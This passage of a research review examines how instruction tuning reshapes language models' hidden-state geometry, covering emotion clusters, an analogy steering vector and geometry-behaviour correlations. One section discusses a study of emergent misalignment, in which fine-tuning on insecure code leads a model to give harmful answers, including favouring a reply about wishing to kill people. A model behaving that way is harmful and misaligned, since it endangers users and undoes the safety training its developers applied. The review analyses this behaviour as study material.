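| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.042 → 0.040 | 0.108 → 0.129 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.044 → 0.091 | 0.117 → 0.066 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.089 → 0.038 | 0.072 → 0.133 |

Compared with the base model, the instruct version of Llama-3-8B grouped texts more by emotion and less by whether they used emotion words. Keeman concludes that instruction tuning reorganises emotions that the model already represents. But Gemma changed in the opposite direction and the smallest model hardly changed, so the effect was not consistent across the three pairs of models. The clusters are also weak, since a score of 0.091 means that the nearest other emotion is only about 10% further away than a text's own group.

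The choice of layer may explain the pattern. Keeman measured geometry at the layer where the probes performed best, and this layer differed between versions. In the probe results for texts with emotion words, the best layer was 18 for base Llama-3-8B and 32, the last, for the instruct version. For Gemma, it was 33 for the base version and 22 for the instruct version. If the silhouettes come from the same layers, the version measured at the deeper layer had the higher emotion score in both cases. The probes were almost perfect at many layers, so tiny differences determined which layer counted as best.

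The layer's depth matters because the prompts asked the model to name the emotion, and Keeman took the hidden state just before the answer. In layers near the output, that state may cluster by emotion only because the model is about to produce an emotion word. Comparing both versions at the same layer would remove this problem.

Keeman calls the geometric results exploratory. None of the 48 tests for emotion clusters across different topics remained significant after correction for multiple testing, and most had little power to detect effects of the observed size.

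### A direction for analogies

A trained behaviour can also correspond to a direction in the hidden states. Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, looked for one linked to explaining things by analogy, in seven pairs of base and instruct models. Xu averaged the hidden states at the end of prompts that asked for an analogy, and subtracted the average for prompts that asked for a literal explanation:

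$$\mathbf{v}=\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{analogy}}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{literal}}$$

Steering, which adds a multiple of $\mathbf{v}$ to the hidden states while the model writes, should then produce more analogies. In the instruct version of Gemma-2-9B, steering raised the quality score for responses to literal prompts from 3.22 to 3.94 out of 5, while random vectors of the same length had no effect. The score is the harmonic mean of a language model's ratings for analogy, fluency and following the instruction.

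Xu obtained such a vector from every base model, but steering had very different results across model families. The table gives the best steered scores on the development set and the cosine similarity between the base and instruct versions of $\mathbf{v}$.

| Pair | Base, steered | Instruct, steered | Highest cosine over all layer pairs | Cosine at the same layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.38 | 3.52 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
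| Gemma-2-9B | 1.36 | 3.90 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 1.88 | 3.87 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.35 | 3.12 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.57 | 3.23 | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.05 | 3.14 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.67 | 3.20 | 0.97 | 0.17 |

Xu's explanation is that models are trained on different amounts of instruction data before instruction tuning. According to Xu, Gemma 2's pre-training excluded such data, while Qwen2.5's included it. Many of the base and instruct pairs that researchers have compared are Qwen models. If a Qwen base model has already learned from instruction data, comparing it with its instruct version underestimates the effect of instruction training.

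The steering scores only partly support the explanation. They compare how good the steered responses are, so a base model that ignores instructions does badly whatever the vector does. Gemma's base models scored about 1.2 out of 5 for following instructions. Even with perfect ratings for analogy and fluency, the harmonic mean could then be no higher than

$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{5}+\frac{1}{5}+\frac{1}{1.2}}\approx2.43$$

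The gain from steering within each base model would be more informative than the gap between the base and instruct scores.

Xu also used KL divergence to measure how far steering shifts next-token probabilities. The shift was at most 0.018 in the base version of Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.094 in the instruct version, and Xu takes the low value to mean that the direction has no path to the output. But the shift was only 0.004 in the instruct version of Qwen2.5-32B, which Xu takes to mean that the path already exists. Because Xu interprets low values in opposite ways, this measure cannot establish whether the path exists.

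The similarity between directions is even weaker support. The Qwen values above 0.9 come from searching every pair of base and instruct layers. At the same layer, the cosines are 0.17 to 0.46 for Qwen and 0.31 to 0.55 for Gemma, so Qwen's direction was no better preserved than Gemma's. Llama has the lowest cosine in the search, although its steering results fall between those of the other two families. Xu therefore shows that a usable direction can exist in an instruct model and have little visible effect in its base model, but not that the amount of instruction data explains the difference.

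### The direction from base to instruct

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) used the whole shift from a base model to its instruct version as a direction. It followed up an earlier finding that fine-tuning a model on code with security flaws can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Giordani proposed that this fine-tuning wears away the effects of earlier post-training and lets the base model's behaviour return.

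The models were Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, its instruct version, and the instruct version after fine-tuning on insecure code. For each example of insecure code, Giordani joined the hidden states of the first 64 response tokens into one long vector of 327,680 numbers. With $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ for a model's average vector at one layer, the direction and each model's position along it are

$$\mathbf{v}=\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{instruct}}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{base}},\qquad s_m=\frac{\boldsymbol{\mu}_m\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

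The fine-tuned model's position was close to the instruct model's in the early layers and moved towards the base model's in deeper layers. Its outputs were also closer to the base model's in one example, where both models gave a much higher probability than the instruct model did to a reply about wishing to kill people.

A model's position along one direction does not measure its movement in other directions. Suppose the base model is at $(0,0)$, the instruct model at $(4,0)$ and the fine-tuned model at $(2,10)$. The fine-tuned model is halfway back to the base along $\mathbf{v}$, but it is 10.2 from each of the other two models, which are only 4 apart. Reporting the full distances would show whether the model had moved back towards the base overall.

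The vector $\mathbf{v}$, which Giordani calls an alignment direction, contains everything that post-training changed, including format and coding style. The measurements also used the same kind of text as the fine-tuning, so some movement was likely whether or not the model became harmful. A good control would be a model fine-tuned on the same insecure code, but with requests that give a legitimate educational reason for it, since that training did not cause the broader harmful behaviour. If this model drifted just as far, the drift would not be a sign of lost safety training.

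To explain why training on code affects ordinary conversation, Giordani computed the main directions of the base-to-instruct change separately for insecure code and for toxic chat. The second direction for code closely matched the first for chat. Giordani argues that the two kinds of text are too different for this to be a coincidence. But a direction shared by such different texts might appear for any text, so linking it to safety would require showing that it is absent for harmless text, such as cooking recipes.

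### Whether geometry predicts behaviour

All these comparisons assume that the arrangement of a model's vectors is related to the model's behaviour. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) measured that relationship in eight instruction-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 5,000 common English nouns.

The researchers used two tasks to collect behavioural data. In the forced-choice task, a model was given a noun and 16 others and chose the two most closely related to it. In the free-association task, it wrote five words associated with a given noun. The researchers treated two nouns as similar if they led to similar choices or associations. They then correlated these similarities with the cosine similarities between the nouns' hidden states, after subtracting the average hidden state to remove the component that all words share.

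| Source of the similarities | Average correlation with a model's hidden states |
|---|---|
| The model's forced choices | 0.43 |
| The model's free associations | 0.18 |
| FastText word vectors | 0.20 |
| BERT | 0.11 |
| Hidden states of the other seven models | 0.74 |

The model's forced choices clearly reflect its geometry, but its free associations match that geometry no better than FastText does, a much older set of word vectors unrelated to the model. One likely reason is that forced choice compares every noun with every other, while free associations rarely overlap.

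The hidden states of other models predicted a model's hidden-state similarities far better than its own behaviour did. In a regression on words held out from training, FastText, BERT and the other models together explained 56.9% of the variance in hidden-state similarity. Adding both kinds of behaviour raised this to 58.7%. Most of the geometry of common nouns is therefore shared between models, and a stage of post-training that affects behaviour may change only a small part of it.

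These correlations also depend on how one extracts the vectors. Forced choices matched the hidden states best about 30% of the way through the network when a prompt focused on the noun, but about 72% when the researchers averaged the states over 50 natural sentences. Comparing two checkpoints at a single layer could therefore miss the layer where geometry and behaviour correlate most strongly.

Schiekiera and colleagues studied finished models and did not test whether a change in geometry predicts a change in behaviour. The two questions can have different answers, because models could agree on which nouns are similar while the small changes from training are unrelated to their choices. For a matched pair, the relevant quantity is

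$$\mathrm{corr}\big(S^{\text{hidden}}_{1}-S^{\text{hidden}}_{0},\;S^{\text{choice}}_{1}-S^{\text{choice}}_{0}\big)$$

where $S$ contains the similarities between all pairs of items, and 0 and 1 stand for the checkpoints before and after training. Nouns would suit a first experiment because the forced-choice method already works for them. To study safety training, the items could be requests, with similarity in behaviour based on how often the model refuses each one and what reasons it gives.
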